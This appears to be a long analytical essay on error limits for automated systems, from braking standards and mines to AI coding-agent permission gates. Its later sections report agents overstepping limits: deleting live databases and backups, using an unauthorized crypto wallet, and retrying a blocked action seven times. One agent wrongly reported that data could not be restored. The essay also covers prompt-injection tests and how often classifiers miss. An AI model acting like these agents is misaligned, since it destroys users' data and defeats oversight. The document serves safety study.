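A maker that underestimates a failure's severity can therefore avoid much of the required proof. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation as "major", having assumed that pilots would recognize and correct it. In two crashes that killed 346 people, the software acted on false readings and the crews failed to regain control. The assumption about the pilots had the same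 effect as an optimistic value for *a* in the arithmetic of human confirmation, and nobody had tested it with the many alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

### Trench plates and parked cars

Automatic emergency braking stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent crash. Braking is easy to undo if the road behind is clear, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a standard for these systems, FMVSS 127, that covers both failing to brake and braking needlessly. The regulation, published in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to avoid hitting a stationary car ahead from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without the driver's help. The car must also avoid pedestrians, including in the dark.

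Two further tests check that the car does not brake when it should not. In one, it drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate 3.7 metres long, 2.4 metres wide and 25 mm thick, of the kind road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each scenario with and without a driver's foot on the brake. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to any deceleration the driver causes. At 0.25 g, a car loses about 9 km/h every second.

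NHTSA gives its reasons in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Steel plates are a known difficulty for some sensors, and drivers in cities pass between parked cars all the time. Consumer Reports wanted no false braking at all, because passengers notice braking at 0.25 g and it could distract the driver. NHTSA replied that braking below 0.25 g is hard to distinguish from wind and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash.

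The limit therefore restricts how hard a car may brake by mistake, not how often. The agency allows no failures, however many times it repeats a test, but it may run each test only once. If a car passes each of the four combinations once, and we treat these as independent trials with the same error rate, that rate could still be as high as 53%. A defibrillator maker, by contrast, must submit at least 300 heart rhythms that do not need a shock.

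Several manufacturers and suppliers opposed the two false-activation tests. The Automotive Safety Council argued that a maker could program a car to pass any specific test, and that current sensors no longer have the weaknesses these tests were meant to reveal. Volkswagen and Hyundai doubted that the scenarios resembled real driving. NHTSA agreed that two tests could not cover every situation, but described them as a minimum that would stop old faults from returning in new technology. That is a fair reason to keep the tests, but because they cover so few situations, passing them is weak evidence of how a car will behave on ordinary roads.

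As alternatives, the agency had considered requiring makers to document that they had followed standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or requiring cars to record data whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than, for example, 20 km/h. Opponents objected to the paperwork, the privacy risks and the difficulty of storing camera images, which are often needed to tell whether the car was right to brake. The agency adopted neither requirement, though it can demand both kinds of information in an investigation. Recorded data would have been the better source for a real error rate, because a fleet meets far more situations in a week than a test track can stage.

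Manufacturers also argued that the requirement to avoid every collision would cause false braking. To stop in time from a high speed, a car has to brake while the obstacle is still far away and its sensors are less certain. Honda gave the example of a road that curves left, where a car parked on the right appears to be straight ahead. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, proposed requiring cars to avoid pedestrians completely only up to 30 km/h. Above that speed, a car would be allowed to hit the test dummy, but at no more than 25 km/h. NHTSA answered that better sensors can recognize the curve and that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed. Better sensors can reduce both false braking and collisions, but with any given sensor, a car that must decide earlier will make more mistakes.

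The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The agency also asked for data on false braking. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change.

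In 2024 the agency had relied partly on tests of six cars from the 2023 model year. One of them avoided hitting the car ahead at least once in every test condition, which is easier than avoiding it every time. In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal an "unnecessary delay" that endangers road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The agency had estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year, so a delay does more harm than good unless it prevents a comparable amount of harm from false braking.

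### A number for mines

An anti-personnel mine is about the simplest machine that acts on a classifier. It explodes when something presses on it or pulls a wire, whether a soldier or a child. The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets numerical limits on how long some of these mines may stay active.

The limits are in the protocol's Technical Annex and apply to mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example by running down a battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Hand-laid mines must meet the same limits if they are outside a marked and monitored area.

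If an army scatters 10,000 mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to remain after a month and up to ten to still work after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10% of the mines, the backup has to disable 99% of those. A manufacturer could show a failure rate below one in a thousand by testing 3,000 mines without a failure. But the protocol requires states only to design and build mines to this standard, and no outside body certifies them. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, it requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentage.

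These figures limit how long a mine can kill the wrong person, but not how likely it is to do so while it works. A farmer also cannot tell a dead mine from a live one, so a field may stay unused long after the last battery has run down. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines however reliably they switch themselves off. Supporters of the protocol can reply that its limits also bind some states that reject a ban.

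### Machines that learn under European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving" behaviour if they perform a safety function. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must also record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

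A safety function is one that protects against a risk, so the rule probably covers software that switches off a weeding laser when a person comes near, but not the software that distinguishes lettuce from weeds. Lawyers can also argue about whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that the maker trains once and leaves unchanged. If the term excludes such networks, many of the classifiers now on sale would not need the independent assessment.

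The AI Act is broader, but its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Providers will have to test a system against metrics and probability thresholds that they set beforehand, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act does not set the thresholds. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied recognized standards. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt.

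A law that covers both hiring software and medical devices can reasonably let providers choose their own metrics, since no single error rate could suit both. But a provider could pick a flattering measure, such as overall accuracy when real targets are rare. Technical standards could prevent this by requiring a separate error rate for each kind of case, as the defibrillator goals do.

### After an error

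Approval rests on predictions, so most authorities also want reports of mistakes in use. Under the AI Act, a provider will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if somebody has died. American makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. These duties work only if somebody notices the harm. A family will report a wrongful shock, but a laser could blind a salmon in one eye without anybody noticing.

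Regulators can also withdraw a machine that passed every test. NHTSA warns that cars with excessive false braking may have a safety defect even if they meet FMVSS 127, though it doesn't define "excessive". In October 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking, and fixed most of them within days with another update. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again 20 months later, after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors.

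| System | Who sets the limit | Is there a number? | Evidence before use | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial shutdown systems | The owner, using IEC 61508 | Yes, for failures to act | Failure-rate calculations, checks on design | Repair, or a return to the design stage |
| Airliners | Aviation authorities | Yes, by severity | Design analysis, component tests, software checks | Mandatory repairs or grounding |
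| Emergency braking | NHTSA | Yes, for braking force but not frequency | Maker's own certification, track tests | Investigation and recall |
| Defibrillators | Heart association goals, later adopted in standards | Yes, for each main rhythm | Hundreds of recorded rhythms, FDA review | Report to the FDA, possible recall |
| Feral-cat traps | Pesticide regulators | Yes, 0.5% of non-target images | Field trials, site assessment | Operator moves or disarms the trap |
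| Weeding machines and lice lasers | Makers and buyers | No public limit on wrongful actions | Buyers' trials | Buyer stops using the machine |
| American autonomous weapons | Department of Defense | None in the directive | Realistic tests, legal review, senior approval unless exempt | Military investigation |
| Scattered anti-personnel mines | Treaty | Yes, 10% at 30 days and 0.1% at 120 | Design by the state or its supplier | Clearance after the fighting |
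| Trading halts | Exchanges and the SEC | Yes for price bands, no for needless halts | Historical data and a long pilot | Annual review, new settings |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Provider, under the AI Act | No general figure | Provider's tests and documents, sometimes an outside assessor | Incident report, correction or withdrawal |

Sectors that have a numerical limit on wrongful actions usually have a clear unit to count, such as a heart rhythm or a photograph of an animal. Air defence has no such unit, as the Patriot's record showed, so an authority that wanted to set a limit there would first have to choose the denominator for the error rate.

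### When the software changes

A certificate applies only to the tested version. But if every change requires full approval, a maker facing months of review may leave a known fault in place.

American and European regulators both allow some planned software changes without a new review. The FDA lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make to the software and how they will test each one. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, machines must keep a log of new versions of their safety software for five years, so an investigator can find out which version was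 running when somebody was hurt.

Such plans work best where a maker can easily repeat the tests. A defibrillator company can run 300 stored heart rhythms through a new version in minutes, whereas a carmaker cannot repeat 275 million miles of driving. But stored tests become less reliable as a company tries more versions on them. A version with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. If the company tries 20 such versions on the same cases, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63%. The company would then release a version that passed by luck. A regulator can prevent this by keeping some test cases secret and replacing them after each use.

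## AI agents that can take irreversible actions

A defibrillator chooses only whether to shock, so its designers could weigh both possible mistakes before selling it. An AI agent with access to a company's computers can delete a database, email a customer or pay a bill, and a mistake in each has different consequences. The right action also depends on what the user meant. Two users can type the same words about the same folder and want different things deleted, whereas a ranger's intentions don't affect whether an animal is a cat. An agent can also face deliberate deception, unlike a system that tells cats from wallabies. An attacker can plant misleading instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection.

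Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user would approve, misjudge what a command affects, follow planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. The company tuned the permission gate in Claude Code mainly for the first two, because it had examples of them. In one example, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared project. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

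### Deleted databases and lost files

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database that the investor Jason Lemkin was using to test the product, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by rolling the system back.

PocketOS makes software that runs car-rental businesses. In 2026, an agent working on its test system deleted the live database and the storage volume's backups, according to *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The rental businesses could not work normally. PocketOS's hosting company later recovered recent data, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 Seconds* (2026). A backup offers little protection against an agent that can delete it along with the original.

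Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for testing on his own computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command that emptied tables in his live database. The setting that should have named a test database pointed to the live one. The setup was partly at fault, because the same command would have been routine on a test database.

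Two other users complained about the same model around that time. The investor Matt Shumer said it had removed "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac, with a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Another user, Kudish, recovered his data from backups, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), most deletions happened when users had given the agent full access with no automatic review and no sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. He said the model tried to redefine the setting that identifies the user's home folder so it could create a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. According to The Decoder's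 *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said this should not happen even in the unprotected mode and added safeguards.

OpenAI had some warning, because its safety report on GPT-5.6 found that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, though still at a low rate. Hyrax (2026), a software blog, quotes the report's explanation that the model assumes "actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". In one internal case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it deleted three others.

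### OpenAI's published cases

In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish incidents in which its agents had acted against instructions or without authorization. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue incidents involving financial, medical, and government data*, counts 19 by mid-October. In one, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. Its written reasoning contains a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". This happened in June, and OpenAI discovered it in September. In another incident, a model that was supposed to look up public data gained access to internal systems and changed them.

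These reports describe how each error happened, which makes them useful, but they don't give an error rate. The scheme is voluntary, as Forlini explains in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), so OpenAI can leave cases out. It also has not published the total number of actions among which the 19 cases occurred. By September 26 the company had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That figure doesn't give a rate either, because one incident can affect many organizations.

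Lists of AI agent incidents compiled by outsiders depend heavily on what developers disclose, so a developer that published nothing would look safest. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists 24 incidents from public documents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sorts each action the agent proposes into one of three tiers. The first contains actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and those the user has approved in advance. These run immediately. Auto mode ignores very broad approvals, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the check.

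The second tier covers changes to files inside the project folder. These also run without a check, since programmers normally keep earlier versions of such files and can review the changes or undo them. Every other action goes to the third tier, where a language model serving as a classifier decides whether it may run.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter, instructed to block if in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the model processes the same information again, with step-by-step reasoning, before deciding. The new Paris defibrillator algorithm double-checks its first analysis in much the same way.

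Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved, and it removes the contents of files and web pages because attackers may have planted instructions there. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks the information to identify where a detail came from. For example, if an agent wants to cancel a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the job belongs to the user or a colleague.

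Anthropic's settings guide describes hard rules that no request can override, such as the default rule against sending private data to outsiders. Softer rules cover destructive actions that a user may want, and the user can override these by describing the exact action. For example, an agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user directly tells it to, but not because the user asked it to "clean up the repo." A company can also require a person to approve particular commands every time, or forbid them before the classifier runs.

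When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the job. A person has to take over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, an unattended session ended at that point. Suppose the gate misses 17% of dangerous actions and its decisions are independent. Without a limit, an agent that kept proposing dangerous actions would eventually get one through. Its chance of doing so before its third refusal would be 43% (1 − 0.83³).

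### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the gate on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. It also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed | Leak attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

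For this gate a false negative is the wrongful action, so the 17% matters most for safety and the 0.4% mostly for convenience.

The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Suppose that agents at a large company take a million actions and overreach in 1,000 of them. The gate would let about 170 of these through, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 300. It would also block about 4,000 harmless actions, so only about one block in six would stop an overreaching action. If the errors were independent, a user whose agent overreached ten times in a year would have an 84% chance of at least one of those actions getting through.

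Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The cases therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

The second stage reduces interruptions but lets more overreaching actions through. If one action in 1,000 is an overreach, it prevents about 81,000 needless blocks in the same million actions and lets through about 104 more overreaching actions. By choosing it, Anthropic accepted one extra overreach for about every 780 interruptions avoided. That may be reasonable when the typical overreach is a deleted branch that a colleague can restore, but not when it wipes a live database with no backup. A company could reasonably make the fast filter's decision final for that kind of action.

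In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" some work, the classifier treated this as permission for a destructive step that the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found that every change did more harm than good.

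### From 7% to 81%

Later tests of the same product gave very different results. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the gate, mostly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a destination was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to a part of the test set that was kept secret from Anthropic. There, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

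Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a far worse figure in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance jobs that don't specify exactly what the agent may touch, and checked 253 changes the agent tried to make against an answer key. The gate let through 81.0% of the excessive changes (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of all the changes were of kinds that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Among the 160 changes the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

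| Test of auto mode | What the gate had to stop | Share it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Artificial attacks | 7% |
| Anthropic's study with paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real overreach by employees' agents | 17% |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier saw | Excessive changes after vague requests | 70% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | The same | 81% |

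Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because the two tests used different tasks. An attempt to send passwords to a stranger looks wrong no matter who asked for it. But if an agent is asked to delete old files and deletes a colleague's, the command looks much like the correct one. The denominators also differ, because AmPermBench's higher figure includes actions that never reached the classifier. Anthropic also changed the software between tests.

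In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of the failure was due to the classifier. They ran the AmPermBench tasks on three products and recorded 143 actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed. For 132 of them, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For instance, the key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, but nobody had told the agent or the gate. When the researchers added one sentence stating whose files the agent could touch, and in which part of the system, the gates caught most of the same actions.

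Stronger models did not reliably help, just as a better radar would not have revealed who owned the border agency's drone. Switching Codex and Qwen Code to more powerful checkers from the same companies slightly increased their misses. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do any of the second-stage checks, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another part of the test, up from 23.

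The colleague's files are lost whether or not the user forbade deleting them, although it is fair not to fault the gate for an action the user never forbade. Agents also seldom stop to ask. In a separate test of 2,208 instructions with varying amounts of detail, Ji, Zhang and colleagues found that when agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Hints that a mistake would affect shared or live systems barely made them less likely to act.

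### Gates from OpenAI and Alibaba

OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code also use a language model to approve actions. Yang and colleagues ran each product's checker twice on the same recorded actions, first with the user's original request and then with the added sentence.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the checker read what the agent's commands returned? | No | Yes, in shortened form | No |
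| Excessive actions allowed, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Excessive actions allowed, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Claude Code's figures come from only 24 excessive actions, so its true miss rate with clear limits could be from about 2% to 26%. The checkers are also inconsistent. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions on three occasions and allowed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A defibrillator's software, by contrast, should give the same answer each time it analyzes the same recording.

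Codex's checker separately rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run where the limits were stated, it judged 30 of the excessive actions to be poorly authorized but only medium-risk, and it allowed 16 of them. Its written reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. This roughly follows the rule that an action needs less certainty when a mistake would do less harm. The approach works only if the checker correctly judges what can be undone, which Replit's agent failed to do.

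Researchers disagree about whether a checker should read the results of earlier commands. Anthropic found that adding them, along with the agent's own text, made its classifier worse at spotting overreach. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding results alone did not reduce misses when the request was vague, but it cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% when the limits were clear. Both findings make sense, because learning that a job belongs to someone else helps the checker only if it also knows that the user wanted to cancel only their own jobs.

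More reading also gives attackers more opportunities. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.4% on the true success rate against Claude in auto mode. If the ten attempts at each scenario tend to end the same way, the sample is effectively 72 tests and the bound rises to about 4%. The gate may also have contributed little, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models running without one. Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, would like more independent confirmation. OpenAI released a new version of its review soon after the test.

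OpenAI also offers developers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions afterwards and can stop the conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. A monitor like this may act too late to prevent an agent from deleting something, but it can stop the agent before it deletes anything else.

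### Robots that take instructions in words

Engineers also use language models to direct robots. If the model misinterprets an instruction, the robot can break an object or injure someone, and there is no earlier version to restore. Errors can come from uncertainty about what the user meant, as with the agent, or about what the camera shows, as with COTSbot.

In 2023 researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind proposed a way to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. The model suggests several next steps and scores each one. The robot keeps every step that scores above a limit, which engineers set using practice tasks. If only one step remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should ask which one. The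 method, called conformal prediction, guarantees a chosen success rate on average, much as the Neyman–Pearson approach caps an error rate. But the guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the practice tasks, and a robot in a household will soon be given some that don't.

A robot's maker can also limit the damage without improving the robot's understanding. An arm that moves slowly and cannot push hard will do less harm when it reaches for the wrong thing. Similarly, many Tasmanian devils would survive a single dose from a Felixer.

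### What carries over from older machines

The cost rule also works well here if it is applied separately to each type of action. A gate that requires the same certainty for a scratch file and a customer database will be too strict with the first or too lax with the second. Companies that use auto mode already make such distinctions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who forbid commands that delete whole folders, and a manager at Garner Health who does not let the agent message other people on its own. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each step himself.

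Delay may be even more useful for agents than for traps, because a cat may leave, while a database that somebody wants to delete will almost certainly still be there tomorrow. An agent should therefore be nearly certain before it deletes anything without a delay. A system can build in the delay by keeping deleted data for 30 days or holding an email for ten minutes, much as an exchange waits 15 seconds before a halt. Some repairs, such as closing a security hole during an attack, cannot wait, but these are a small part of most agents' work.

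Undo goes further by making the action itself reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests checkers in a system that runs each command first and rolls it back if they block it, so they can judge the command by its consequences. Files are unusual in that a computer can copy them easily and restore them exactly. The method cannot revive a poisoned fox or recall an email or a payment, and it fails if the agent can also delete the copies.

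Caps on scale are useful here, as the limit of eight cartridges is for a Felixer. Anthropic reports that one of its own agents tried to stop processes in about 2,000 units of a computing cluster at once and to delete work in progress on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a rule against stopping more than, say, 20 units without approval would have blocked it even if the classifier had missed it. Such a rule has to count what would be lost rather than the number of commands, since one short command can delete an entire database.

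AI agents can also be released in stages, as COTSbot was. Its developers approved each injection before they let the robot work unsupervised. Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option, then made it the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026 and gave large companies more time to review the change. Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Each stage of Anthropic's release added a great many users at once, whereas COTSbot's developers were watching one robot.

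Published error counts would help buyers compare products, just as results for each heart rhythm help them compare defibrillators. Anthropic has published more figures than most makers of the machines described above, including an unflattering one. Its figures would be more useful if they included separate miss rates for deletions, payments and messages, for both clear and vague requests.

### What does not carry over

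A defibrillator company can reuse its test recordings because fibrillation will look the same next year, but an agent's gate faces new tools, new tasks and attackers who learn which attempts fail. The software also changes quickly. Claude Code was at version 2.1.205 when Trajectory Labs tested it in July 2026 and at 2.1.311 when Yang and colleagues ran their experiment. Anthropic had also replaced the classifier's model since publishing the 17% figure, so that figure was measured on a gate that most users no longer have.

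The base rate is also unstable. When users named the exact target in Yang and colleagues' tests, the agents proposed excessive actions in at most 3% of requests. When users asked for an action on a range of items without specifying whose, the share rose to 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex. The same gate on the same computer can therefore go from fairly safe to dangerous when the user starts typing shorter instructions. Moving a trap also changes its base rate, but a ranger can survey the animals at the new site first.

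The assumption of independent errors is least justified for agents. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and checker, so a misunderstanding that led to an action may also have led to its approval. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. An attacker who finds wording that works on one agent can also try it on every other agent with the same software, whereas a Felixer's mistakes about wallabies don't spread this way. The calculation for two independent valves would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that two language models both fail.

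### Asking, filtering or forbidding

The best argument for always asking a person is that only the user knows what they meant. No classifier could have found the missing rule behind those 132 actions, but the user could have supplied it in a few words. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits stated, the agents proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs.

The evidence supports asking the user a question before the work begins more than prompting them at every step. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, only 47.7% of the practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully, and one said there was "no way" to go through them all. People do better with a few important decisions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

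Supporters of automated gates can point out that without one, users often would not review actions carefully. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks switched off. For those users, a gate that misses 17% of overreaching actions prevents most of the harm they are exposed to. The gate also works as well at the end of a long session as at the start, whereas Anthropic's paid testers got worse. Anthropic concedes that the same gate could be less safe for someone who reads every prompt.

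The third option is to withhold from the agent the power to take irreversible actions. *AC4A* (2026) describes a design in which the agent has only the permissions the user has granted and must ask for more. The experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) put a hard technical block in front of actions that coding agents were not supposed to take. The agents tried to cross it in five of 90 steps, and it stopped them every time. One agent repeated the request seven times in a single run. A classifier that missed 17% of attempts would probably have let at least one of the seven through, whereas repeating a request does not make a fixed block more likely to fail.

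A block of this kind doesn't depend on estimating what the user meant, and prompt injection cannot override it. But it stops only the actions on its list, and somebody has to keep that list up to date. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious, since every new tool needs its own settings. Users also want some irreversible things done, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and an agent that can never do them is less useful.

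Leaving irreversible actions to a person may limit an agent only slightly, since only about 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. If the agent drafted emails and prepared payments for a person to approve, but did everything else freely, the person would have about eight decisions to make per thousand tool calls. A person could review that many, but would still need to know enough about the other 992 calls to judge those eight.
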